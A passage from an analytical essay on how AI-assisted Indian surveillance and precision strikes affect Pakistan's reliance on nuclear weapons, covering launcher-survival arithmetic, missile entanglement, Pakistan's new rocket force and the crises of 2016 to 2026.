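Clary and Narang assumed that India would have to use nuclear weapons, partly because its surveillance was too imprecise and a nuclear blast can destroy a launcher without an exact location. AI software could combine radar, drone and signals data to locate a launcher precisely enough for a conventional missile to destroy it. Vice Admiral Vijay Shankar, another former commander of India's nuclear forces, argued as early as 2014 that conventional weapons were sufficient, and he presented them as complementing India's no-first-use pledge. Pakistan is unlikely to find this reassuring, because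 the pledge does not rule out a disarming attack with conventional weapons.

### India's replies, and what has changed since 2019

India officially answers that its doctrine has not changed. It can also point out that it needs long-range missiles to deter China, that its satellites and drones have many other uses, and that missile defences protect cities.

Clary and Narang accept that China explains some of the build-up, but not all of it. India's first submarine-launched missile, for example, had a range of about 750 kilometres and could reach only Pakistan from Indian waters. They also think it unlikely that Indian scientists were simply building whatever they could, or that India was bluffing to make Pakistan overspend.

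According to Aqeel Akhtar's CISS article, India has since put Russian S-400 air defences into service (2022), tested a long-range missile with multiple warheads (March 2024) and commissioned its third ballistic-missile submarine (April 2026). The first two would help India carry out a disarming strike. The submarine is a weaker example, because a country that can retaliate from the sea has less need to strike first.

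Ahyousha Khan concedes that India's strategic non-nuclear weapons are still in development and that India could not yet use them against Pakistan's critical strategic forces without suffering retaliation. She worries about where India's investment in them will lead over the next decade or so.

### Fifty launchers: an illustration

A disarming strike is demanding even if each launcher is very likely to be destroyed. Suppose Pakistan has 50 launchers, and India finds and destroys each one independently with probability 0.94. That probability is illustrative and does not estimate what India can do. It is taken from the Indian army's accuracy claim, which measured something much easier. On average, three launchers would survive, and the chance that none would is 0.94 to the power of 50, or about 4.5 per cent.

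A figure of fifty launchers may be too low. Kristensen and colleagues cite a 2020 American estimate of "fewer than 50" launchers for each of Pakistan's two operational medium-range missiles, the Shaheen-II and the Ghauri. Together the two would have fewer than 100, not counting launchers for any shorter-range missiles.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each one | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
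| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.94 | 3 | 4.5% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 25 | less than one in a quadrillion |
| 100 | 0.94 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | effectively zero |

For a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 50, India would have to succeed against each launcher with probability 0.998.

The table unrealistically assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. Thick cloud, a jammed data link or a trick that fools the targeting software would lower India's chances against many launchers at once. Suppose that India's system destroys each launcher with probability 0.99 on nine days out of ten, but only 0.49 on the tenth. The average is still 0.94, and three of the 50 launchers still survive on average. But the chance of destroying all of them rises to about 54 per cent, and one day in ten about 25 survive. A Pakistani general would worry about the 54 per cent chance of losing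 every launcher, even if the risk of 25 surviving worried an Indian prime minister.

Launchers are most vulnerable before they leave their garages. At the Pano Aqil garrison in Sindh, Kristensen and colleagues identify eight garages with room for six launchers each, and a ninth with room for five vehicles. If 50 launchers were inside and a hit on a garage destroyed everything in it, India would need to hit nine fixed buildings to destroy them all. With a 94 per cent chance of hitting each building, it would have about a 57 per cent chance of hitting all nine. Some of the spaces probably hold support vehicles, but Pakistan would still have a clear reason to send launchers out early in a crisis.

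Decoys help Pakistan protect its missile launchers. Clary and Narang quote a RAND analysis that calls a launcher "little more than a dressed-up tractor-trailer rig", so copies are cheap. If Pakistan mixed 50 convincing copies with its 50 launchers, and India had enough missiles for only half the targets, 26 or 27 real launchers would survive on average.

Missile defence helps India only after a nearly perfect first strike. Suppose Pakistan has 50 launchers, each survivor fires one missile, and India intercepts 70 per cent of the missiles. If India has a 0.94 probability of destroying each launcher in the first strike, missile defence raises the chance that nothing gets through from 4.5 to about 40 per cent. If that probability is 0.5, the chance is only 0.03 per cent even with missile defence. Pakistan is developing a missile with several warheads, the Ababeel, to overwhelm such defences,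 but Clary and Narang point out that India could then destroy several warheads by hitting one missile.

Pakistan does not know which of these numbers are close to the truth. Ahyousha Khan notes that outsiders cannot verify the Indian army's claims about AI, but thinks the claims alone will make Pakistan's decisions harder in the next confrontation. Aqeel Akhtar makes the same point more generally: "Perceived vulnerability can be as destabilizing as actual vulnerability." This is reasonable, because one mistake is much worse than the other. If Pakistan wrongly assumes that its launchers are safe, it could lose its deterrent. If it wrongly assumes they are in danger, it spends money on decoys and moves its weapons more than it needs to. But Clary and Narang warn that militants might steal nuclear weapons that are constantly on the road.

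### Less time to decide

Indian missiles can already reach Pakistan in a few minutes. Khan and colleagues argue that hypersonic missiles would leave almost no time to react. Ahyousha Khan expects faster weapons and automated surveillance to cut the time leaders have to decide from hours to minutes, creating a "use it or lose it" dilemma in which Pakistan might fire its nuclear weapons for fear of losing them.

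AI could shorten the time between a Pakistani launcher leaving its garage and an Indian commander learning where it is. A crew that once expected to stay hidden for hours might have only minutes. The way Pakistan stores its warheads in peacetime could make this worse. Samar Mubarakmand, a former director of the country's missile complex, said in 2013 that Pakistan stored each warhead in three or four parts at separate sites and assembled it "only at the eleventh hour". If the government feared it would not have time to do this, it might assemble warheads sooner, send them out with the launchers, or let field commanders fire if they lost contact with headquarters.

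The Pakistani authors do not predict that last step, which Pakistan officially rules out. Khan and colleagues discuss delegation to Indian officers in charge of conventional missiles, and their example is the BrahMos that India fired into Pakistan in 2022. Yasir Hussain and Dalir Khan, in The News International, worry that AI could tempt India to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack.

Early use is the least convincing part of this argument. Firing first would bring Indian nuclear retaliation, so it makes sense only if Pakistan expects to lose nearly everything by waiting. In most of the cases above, Pakistan would not lose that much. Early dispersal is much more likely, and Pakistan's air force has practised it for decades.

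Dispersal could still start a nuclear war, because India might misread it. In 2012 a group of retired Indian officials, including a former commander of the nuclear forces, proposed reinterpreting India's no-first-use pledge. Under their proposal, an adversary would count as initiating nuclear use once it fitted warheads to missiles and deployed them with intent to fire. Pakistan might fit warheads and deploy missiles only to protect them, and India would have to guess its intent.

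### When a conventional missile looks nuclear

Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, so that one side can confuse a conventional attack with a nuclear one, or an attack on conventional forces with an attack on nuclear forces. Aqeel Akhtar's main example is the BrahMos missile. He writes that its conventional and nuclear versions look identical, so Pakistan could not tell which was coming and might assume it was nuclear.

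It is unclear whether a nuclear version of BrahMos exists. Clary and Narang found that a Russian official had called the missile nuclear-capable, but that India had not officially given it a nuclear role. Ahyousha Khan thinks it has that role in practice, because India has fitted it to aircraft under the command that controls its nuclear weapons. Even if no nuclear version exists, Pakistan's radar operators could not be sure that an incoming BrahMos was conventional.

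The targets can be as ambiguous as the missiles. Pakistani repair contracts suggest that India's strikes in May 2025 damaged Masroor air base, near Karachi. The base houses three squadrons of Mirages, the aircraft that Kristensen and colleagues consider most likely to carry Pakistan's nuclear bombs. India may have wanted only to stop conventional air raids, but Pakistan could have seen the attack as the start of a campaign against its nuclear deterrent. Pakistan adds to the ambiguity because all its nuclear-capable launchers can probably fire conventional weapons too.

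Pakistan did not act as if it had mistaken the BrahMos strikes of May 2025 for a nuclear attack. Khan and colleagues credit Pakistan's "calculated response" but fear that it might have less time to stay calm in another crisis. One crisis is weak evidence either way. AI plays only a small part here. It may give India more targets worth a missile, but the ambiguity comes from the missile and its target.

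### What each argument predicts

The four arguments lead to different behaviour, and only some of it counts as greater nuclear reliance.

| Pressure on Pakistan | More warheads | Higher readiness | Earlier or wider threats | Better hiding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wider conventional gap | Perhaps, for the battlefield | No | Yes | No |
| Launchers easier to track | Perhaps, as insurance | Yes, in a crisis | No | Yes |
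| Less warning | No | Yes | Perhaps | Yes, through early dispersal |
| Missiles that look nuclear | No | Perhaps | Perhaps, to deter their use | No |

The prediction of more warheads has been inaccurate so far. Clary and Narang cited estimates that Pakistan might have as many as 250 by 2025, whereas Kristensen and colleagues estimated the actual number at about 170. Readiness is much harder to judge, because Pakistan could store assembled warheads in a tunnel without satellites detecting them.

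The most visible evidence is that Pakistan is hiding its weapons better. It has built what look like underground stores at several missile garrisons, and it appears to be adding tunnels and reinforcing bunkers near Sargodha. Khan and colleagues recommend more such measures, including mobile missiles and hardened command posts. But much of this building is too old to be a response to Indian AI. Pakistan added the last three launcher garages at Pano Aqil in 2017 and has been expanding the Akro garrison since 2004. Hiding weapons also need not mean relying on them more, because a government confident that its launchers will survive can wait before using them.

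The sea would be the best place to hide nuclear weapons. Pakistan tested the Babur-3, a nuclear-capable cruise missile for submarines, in January 2017 and again in March 2018. By mid-2025 it had not announced another test.

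## The case that precise conventional weapons reduce that reliance

Other analysts expect accurate conventional weapons to make Pakistan rely less on its nuclear arsenal, based on two separate arguments. Many Pakistani strategists say that nuclear threats did not stop India's strikes in May 2025, so Pakistan needs conventional missiles to answer the next ones. If they are right, Pakistan could put off any nuclear decision and will choose to invoke nuclear weapons later in a crisis. Indian leaders say that limited, precise strikes have exposed Pakistan's nuclear threats as a bluff, which would mean that India will strike however early Pakistan makes them.

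### The Pakistani argument

Dawn's *27 years after Chagai* (2025), published less than three weeks after the ceasefire, argued that Pakistan's nuclear arsenal had deterred full-scale war but not limited strikes, of which it counted three in nine years. It recommended modern fighters, air defences and precision munitions so that India would stand to lose too much from such strikes. It also discussed Pakistan's "catalytic posture", the practice of signalling nuclear readiness so that foreign governments step in. It said this had worked well but would become less effective if Pakistan overused it.

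A year later, Dawn's *Reimagining deterrence, 28 years after Chagai* (2026) explained how conventional weapons could raise the nuclear threshold. Suppose India destroys hangars at a Pakistani air base. If Pakistan can destroy hangars at an Indian base in return, it can retaliate and stop there. Otherwise, its leaders must either accept the loss or start hinting at nuclear weapons.

Conventional missiles can reduce Pakistan's reliance on nuclear threats only if they do real damage. Pakistan fired them at Indian bases in May 2025, but there is no clear visual evidence that they did serious harm. A weak reply may satisfy the Pakistani public without deterring India from attacking again. A long exchange would also favour India, which can afford more missiles. If Pakistan ran out first, its leaders would have to choose between making nuclear threats and backing down.

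Pakistani writers agree on the need for conventional weapons but disagree about whether nuclear deterrence failed. Rabia Akhtar says it worked "at the level at which it was designed to work", because it prevented a general war. Tasleem calls the promise of full-spectrum deterrence "huge but false", since Pakistan's strategic elite had said it would prevent aggression of every size. Tasleem is right about the policy as Pakistan advertised it. Akhtar's defence fits the narrower aim of keeping Indian troops out of Pakistan, and no Indian armoured force crossed the border.

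Zamir Akram, a former ambassador who advises Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, argues in *Deterrence dynamics in South Asia* (2026) that nuclear weapons forced India to hold back in 2019 and 2025, when it could have carried out its Cold Start invasion plan but did not. But India may not have wanted to invade. On the first night of the 2025 fighting, it said it would stop if Pakistan did.

Akhtar does not want "louder nuclear signaling", whereas Akram wants Pakistan to consider deploying nuclear weapons. Akram's emphasis seems to have changed within weeks. On 1 June 2026 Dawn quoted him as saying that the space for conventional war had grown and "raised the nuclear threshold". A week later the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reported that India appeared to have deployed nuclear warheads, and on 24 June Akram wrote that Pakistan should consider doing the same.

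### The Army Rocket Force Command

Pakistan's main step towards a stronger conventional reply is the Army Rocket Force Command. Akhtar describes it as an independent army command for conventional missiles that gives leaders options between diplomacy and nuclear escalation. Its commander, Lieutenant General Nauman Zakaria, spoke at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence conference in Singapore, at the end of May 2026. According to Dawn, he called it "a strictly conventional force" with a command structure entirely separate from that of Pakistan's nuclear forces.

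Its best-known weapons are the Fatah missiles. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026), the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood lists the Fatah-I and Fatah-II among the weapons Pakistan used in May 2025. Pakistan tested the Fatah-IV, a cruise missile, in mid-May 2026. It has also tested the Fatah-3, which Mehdi discussed in *Pakistan's Fatah-3 Test and the Changing Calculus of Conventional Deterrence* (November 2026).

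The separate command is supposed to make these missiles safer to use. Pakistan's Babur and Shaheen missiles have a nuclear role, and Akram says Pakistan kept them out of the 2025 fighting to avoid unintended escalation. He says Pakistan is developing a separate rocket force for the same reason. In a crisis, Pakistan could fire a Fatah without using a missile that India associates with nuclear weapons.

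India might still misread the launch. Tasleem points out that any Pakistani missile in May 2025 could have looked to India like the start of a nuclear attack. Indian radar operators can follow a missile's speed and course but cannot see which headquarters ordered the launch. Akram puts the reaction time at three minutes. The separation would reassure India more if the conventional missiles also looked different from nuclear ones and had their own bases.

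Kristensen and Korda (2026) point out in *World nuclear forces* that conventional and nuclear forces also become entangled when they share a base or an area of operations. AI could make this worse. If India used drones and its signals software to hunt Fatah launchers, it would probably come across nuclear launchers too, and Pakistan could not be sure which launchers India was looking for.

Some Pakistani statements also weaken the message that the country's conventional and nuclear forces are separate. Akram wants Pakistan to "seamlessly integrate" its nuclear capabilities with conventional ones, including the rocket force. After the 2019 crisis, Kidwai, the former head of the nuclear planning staff, praised the "seamless integration" of nuclear and conventional strategy. Pakistan could plan for both kinds of weapon together while keeping their launch orders separate, but Indian commanders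 would have to trust that the orders were separate.

Conventional missiles may supplement Pakistan's nuclear forces rather than replace them. Dawn has doubts about the old doctrine but still calls the nuclear arsenal indispensable. Akhtar wants both a survivable nuclear deterrent and better conventional forces. He thinks the air-launched Ra'ad-II missile could become more prominent in full-spectrum deterrence.

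Pakistan has not withdrawn that policy either. Dunya News' *NCA adviser says India's policies threaten strategic stability in South Asia* (2026) reports that Mazhar Jamil, an adviser to the National Command Authority, described it in October as a key pillar of the regional balance. In November, The Friday Times' *Can Full Spectrum Deterrence Keep Up The Strategic Equilibrium* (2026) still treated it as Pakistan's current posture. Pakistan therefore still intends its nuclear weapons to deter as wide a range of attacks as it did before the conflict. Its reliance on them would fall only if its leaders waited longer before invoking them.

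### Modi's three principles and the nuclear "bluff"

On 12 May 2025, two days after the ceasefire, Modi told Indians that the strikes had set a "new normal" and listed three principles. India would decide for itself how to answer a terrorist attack. "Nuclear blackmail" would not stop it from striking. It would treat governments that sponsor terrorists the same way as the terrorists.

Akhtar objects that the word "blackmail" makes Pakistan's deterrent seem illegitimate even when Pakistan is answering strikes on its territory. Sood thinks the speech warned Pakistan's military that India might not limit its next response to terrorist targets. India has not softened its position since. Hindustan Times' *India ready for ‘every kind of strike’ against terrorism* (2026) reported a similar warning from the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, that September.

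The claim that Pakistan was bluffing predates the speech. Sood describes it as public rhetoric after the 2019 Balakot strike, as an Indian general election approached, and contrasts it with the government's measured official briefing. In his history of the last three crises, India struck harder each time, but Pakistan's nuclear signals did not increase to match.

| Crisis | India's attack | Pakistan's military reply | Pakistan's nuclear signals |
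| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Five teams raided across the Line of Control | None; it denied that the raid had happened | None |
| 2019 | Aircraft bombed a site near Balakot | Air strikes the next day | Army spokesman announced a National Command Authority meeting |
| 2025 | Missiles and drones hit nine sites, then air bases | Drones and conventional missiles | Reports of a National Command Authority meeting, which the defence minister denied |

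This record fits the Indian argument, but it fits the Pakistani one too, because Pakistan's conventional replies also grew. Pakistan may have said less about nuclear weapons in 2025 because India no longer believed its threats, or because Pakistan had other ways to respond.

The evidence does not show that the nuclear threats are a bluff, because India has not tested Pakistan's threat to use nuclear weapons against an invading army. In April 2025 Pakistan's defence minister spoke of nuclear use only if the country's existence was in danger. India's strikes showed that Pakistan would not start a nuclear war over damaged runways, but they give little evidence of what it would do if Indian tanks were approaching Lahore.

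Sood also doubts that the strikes have achieved their main purpose. He thinks they have not made Pakistan stop using jihadi groups and mostly serve to satisfy the Indian public. If he is right, India should expect more attacks and its leaders will face pressure to strike again.

### Whether AI kept the fighting contained

Sareen (2025) makes the strongest claim for AI's calming effect. *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia* calls India's AI-enhanced systems "pivotal" in speeding up decisions, minimising casualties and "avoiding uncontrolled escalation". AI could plausibly help in this way. More accurate strikes kill fewer bystanders, which puts Pakistan's government under less pressure to retaliate, and a better picture of the battlefield makes a panicked decision less likely.

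The events of May 2025 give this claim little support. The fighting escalated over four days until India bombed an air base near Pakistan's nuclear planning headquarters, and it ended after American diplomats intervened. India's clearest attempt at restraint was to avoid military targets on the first night, a political decision that needed no AI. Sareen's account of the losses is also one-sided because it repeats India's report that its air and ground assets suffered no significant damage, although India lost at least two aircraft.

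Akram thinks AI had the opposite effect, with AI-assisted target selection making conventional operations more lethal and putting both countries on an "escalation elevator" instead of a ladder. He gives no example of an AI system changing a decision to escalate. Even so, precision can make strikes more likely as well as less harmful, because leaders may approve a strike more readily if they expect few civilian deaths.

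### The risk of calling the bluff again

The lack of nuclear use in three crises is weak evidence that the next one will be safe. Even if each crisis carried a 20 per cent risk of nuclear use, which is probably far too high, there would be a 51 per cent chance of getting through three without any. Even a small risk adds up if crises keep happening. At 2 per cent each, the chance of nuclear use in at least one of ten crises would be about 18 per cent.

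The risk may also grow from one crisis to the next. Dawn noted in 2025 that an attack on a hillside at Balakot had given way to strikes on the Pakistani heartland, setting a higher baseline for the next clash. Leaders in both countries would have to do more to look as tough as last time. Sood expects Modi's "new normal" to make casualties more likely and a way out harder to find. An Indian government convinced that every Pakistani warning is a bluff might also ignore a real one.

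### What Pakistan has changed since May 2025

Pakistan's conduct since the conflict points in both directions, and only some of it has much to do with AI.

| Pakistan's conduct | Most likely cause | Effect on nuclear reliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rocket force and Fatah tests | India's missiles, drones and surveillance, including AI | Lower, if leaders invoke nuclear weapons later |
| Higher defence spending | The May 2025 conflict | Unclear |
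| Less public display of nuclear weapons | The May 2025 conflict and the army's domestic image | Perhaps slightly lower |
| No increase in estimated warheads | Unclear | No visible change |
| Review of nuclear deployments | Indian warheads on submarines | Higher, if Pakistan deploys any |

It is hard to tell how much AI influenced the creation of the rocket force. Zakaria told the Singapore conference that emerging technologies were leaving less time for decisions, and Akhtar lists AI-enabled surveillance as one of the pressures behind Pakistan's modernisation. But some of India's most damaging strikes in 2025 were on air bases, which it could find without AI.

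Estimates of Pakistan's warhead stockpile show no sign of greater reliance on nuclear weapons. SIPRI estimated that Pakistan had 170 warheads in January of 2024, 2025 and 2026, while India's total rose from 172 to 180 and then 190. Kristensen and colleagues have projected that Pakistan could have about 200 by the late 2020s. To reach 200 by the end of 2029, it would have to add an average of seven or eight a year from January 2026.

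Pakistan may still be building warheads even though the estimate of its arsenal is flat. Pakistan publishes no figures, so Kristensen and Korda base their estimate on what they can observe of its forces and on how much plutonium and enriched uranium it has probably produced. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) says that Pakistan kept accumulating this material and developing new delivery systems in 2025. Kristensen and Korda expect the arsenal to grow over the next decade but note that forecasts vary considerably.

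Tasleem links a spike in defence spending and the new rocket force to a greater emphasis on conventional forces. The spending increase would be better evidence if Pakistan published how much it spends on each kind of weapon, because a larger budget can pay for both Fatah missiles and nuclear warheads.

She also compares two anniversaries in May 2026. The state celebrated the previous year's fighting with large displays of conventional weapons and portraits of military leaders, but no nuclear-capable missiles. The anniversary of the 1998 nuclear tests passed with brief statements on social media. Tasleem partly attributes the contrast to domestic politics. The army can take credit for a battlefield success, whereas scientists and a civilian government share the credit for the bomb. The army could therefore change its public displays without changing its war plans.

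Pakistan's warnings have not softened. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan condemns Indian defence minister's remarks threatening military aggression* (2026) reports that the Foreign Office promised a forceful response to any attack that October.

### India's submarine warheads and Pakistan's October statement

SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026) lists 12 Indian warheads as deployed in January 2026, up from none a year earlier. SIPRI counts warheads as deployed when they are with missiles or aircraft, not in central storage. Kristensen and Korda write more cautiously that India "may have started" to put a small number of warheads on a single submarine making occasional patrols. They infer this from the patrols and from India's practice of keeping missiles in sealed canisters. Akram goes further, suggesting that the 12 may be spread across all three of India's nuclear-powered submarines.

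Pakistan's first official response was mild. ARY News' *Pakistan not surprised by India nuclear warhead deployment* (2026) reported the Foreign Office's comment on 11 June. By 20 October the tone was sharper, and Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan sounds Alarm over India’s Submarine-Based Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reported a warning about India's growing sea-based forces.

That same week, two advisers to the National Command Authority told a seminar in Islamabad that Pakistan "will review and reconsider all options for appropriate deployments". The Express Tribune editorial *No to strategic imbalance* (2026) quotes them and says they suspected India of moving towards a posture that would allow it to use nuclear weapons first.

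SIPRI lists no deployed Pakistani warheads. If Pakistan began keeping even a few on missiles in peacetime, its nuclear forces would be at higher readiness and it would be relying more on nuclear weapons. So far the advisers have promised only a review. They also said Pakistan would keep its policy of ambiguity, so outsiders might not learn the outcome.

The editorial includes "AI-based strike capabilities" in its own list of Indian threats, but the advisers' quoted concern was India's nuclear posture. AI could still matter indirectly. Akram suspects that India's deployment is part of an effort to be able to destroy Pakistan's nuclear forces in a first strike, and AI-enabled surveillance could help India find the launchers. But even without AI, Indian warheads at sea would give Pakistan a reason to consider deploying its own.
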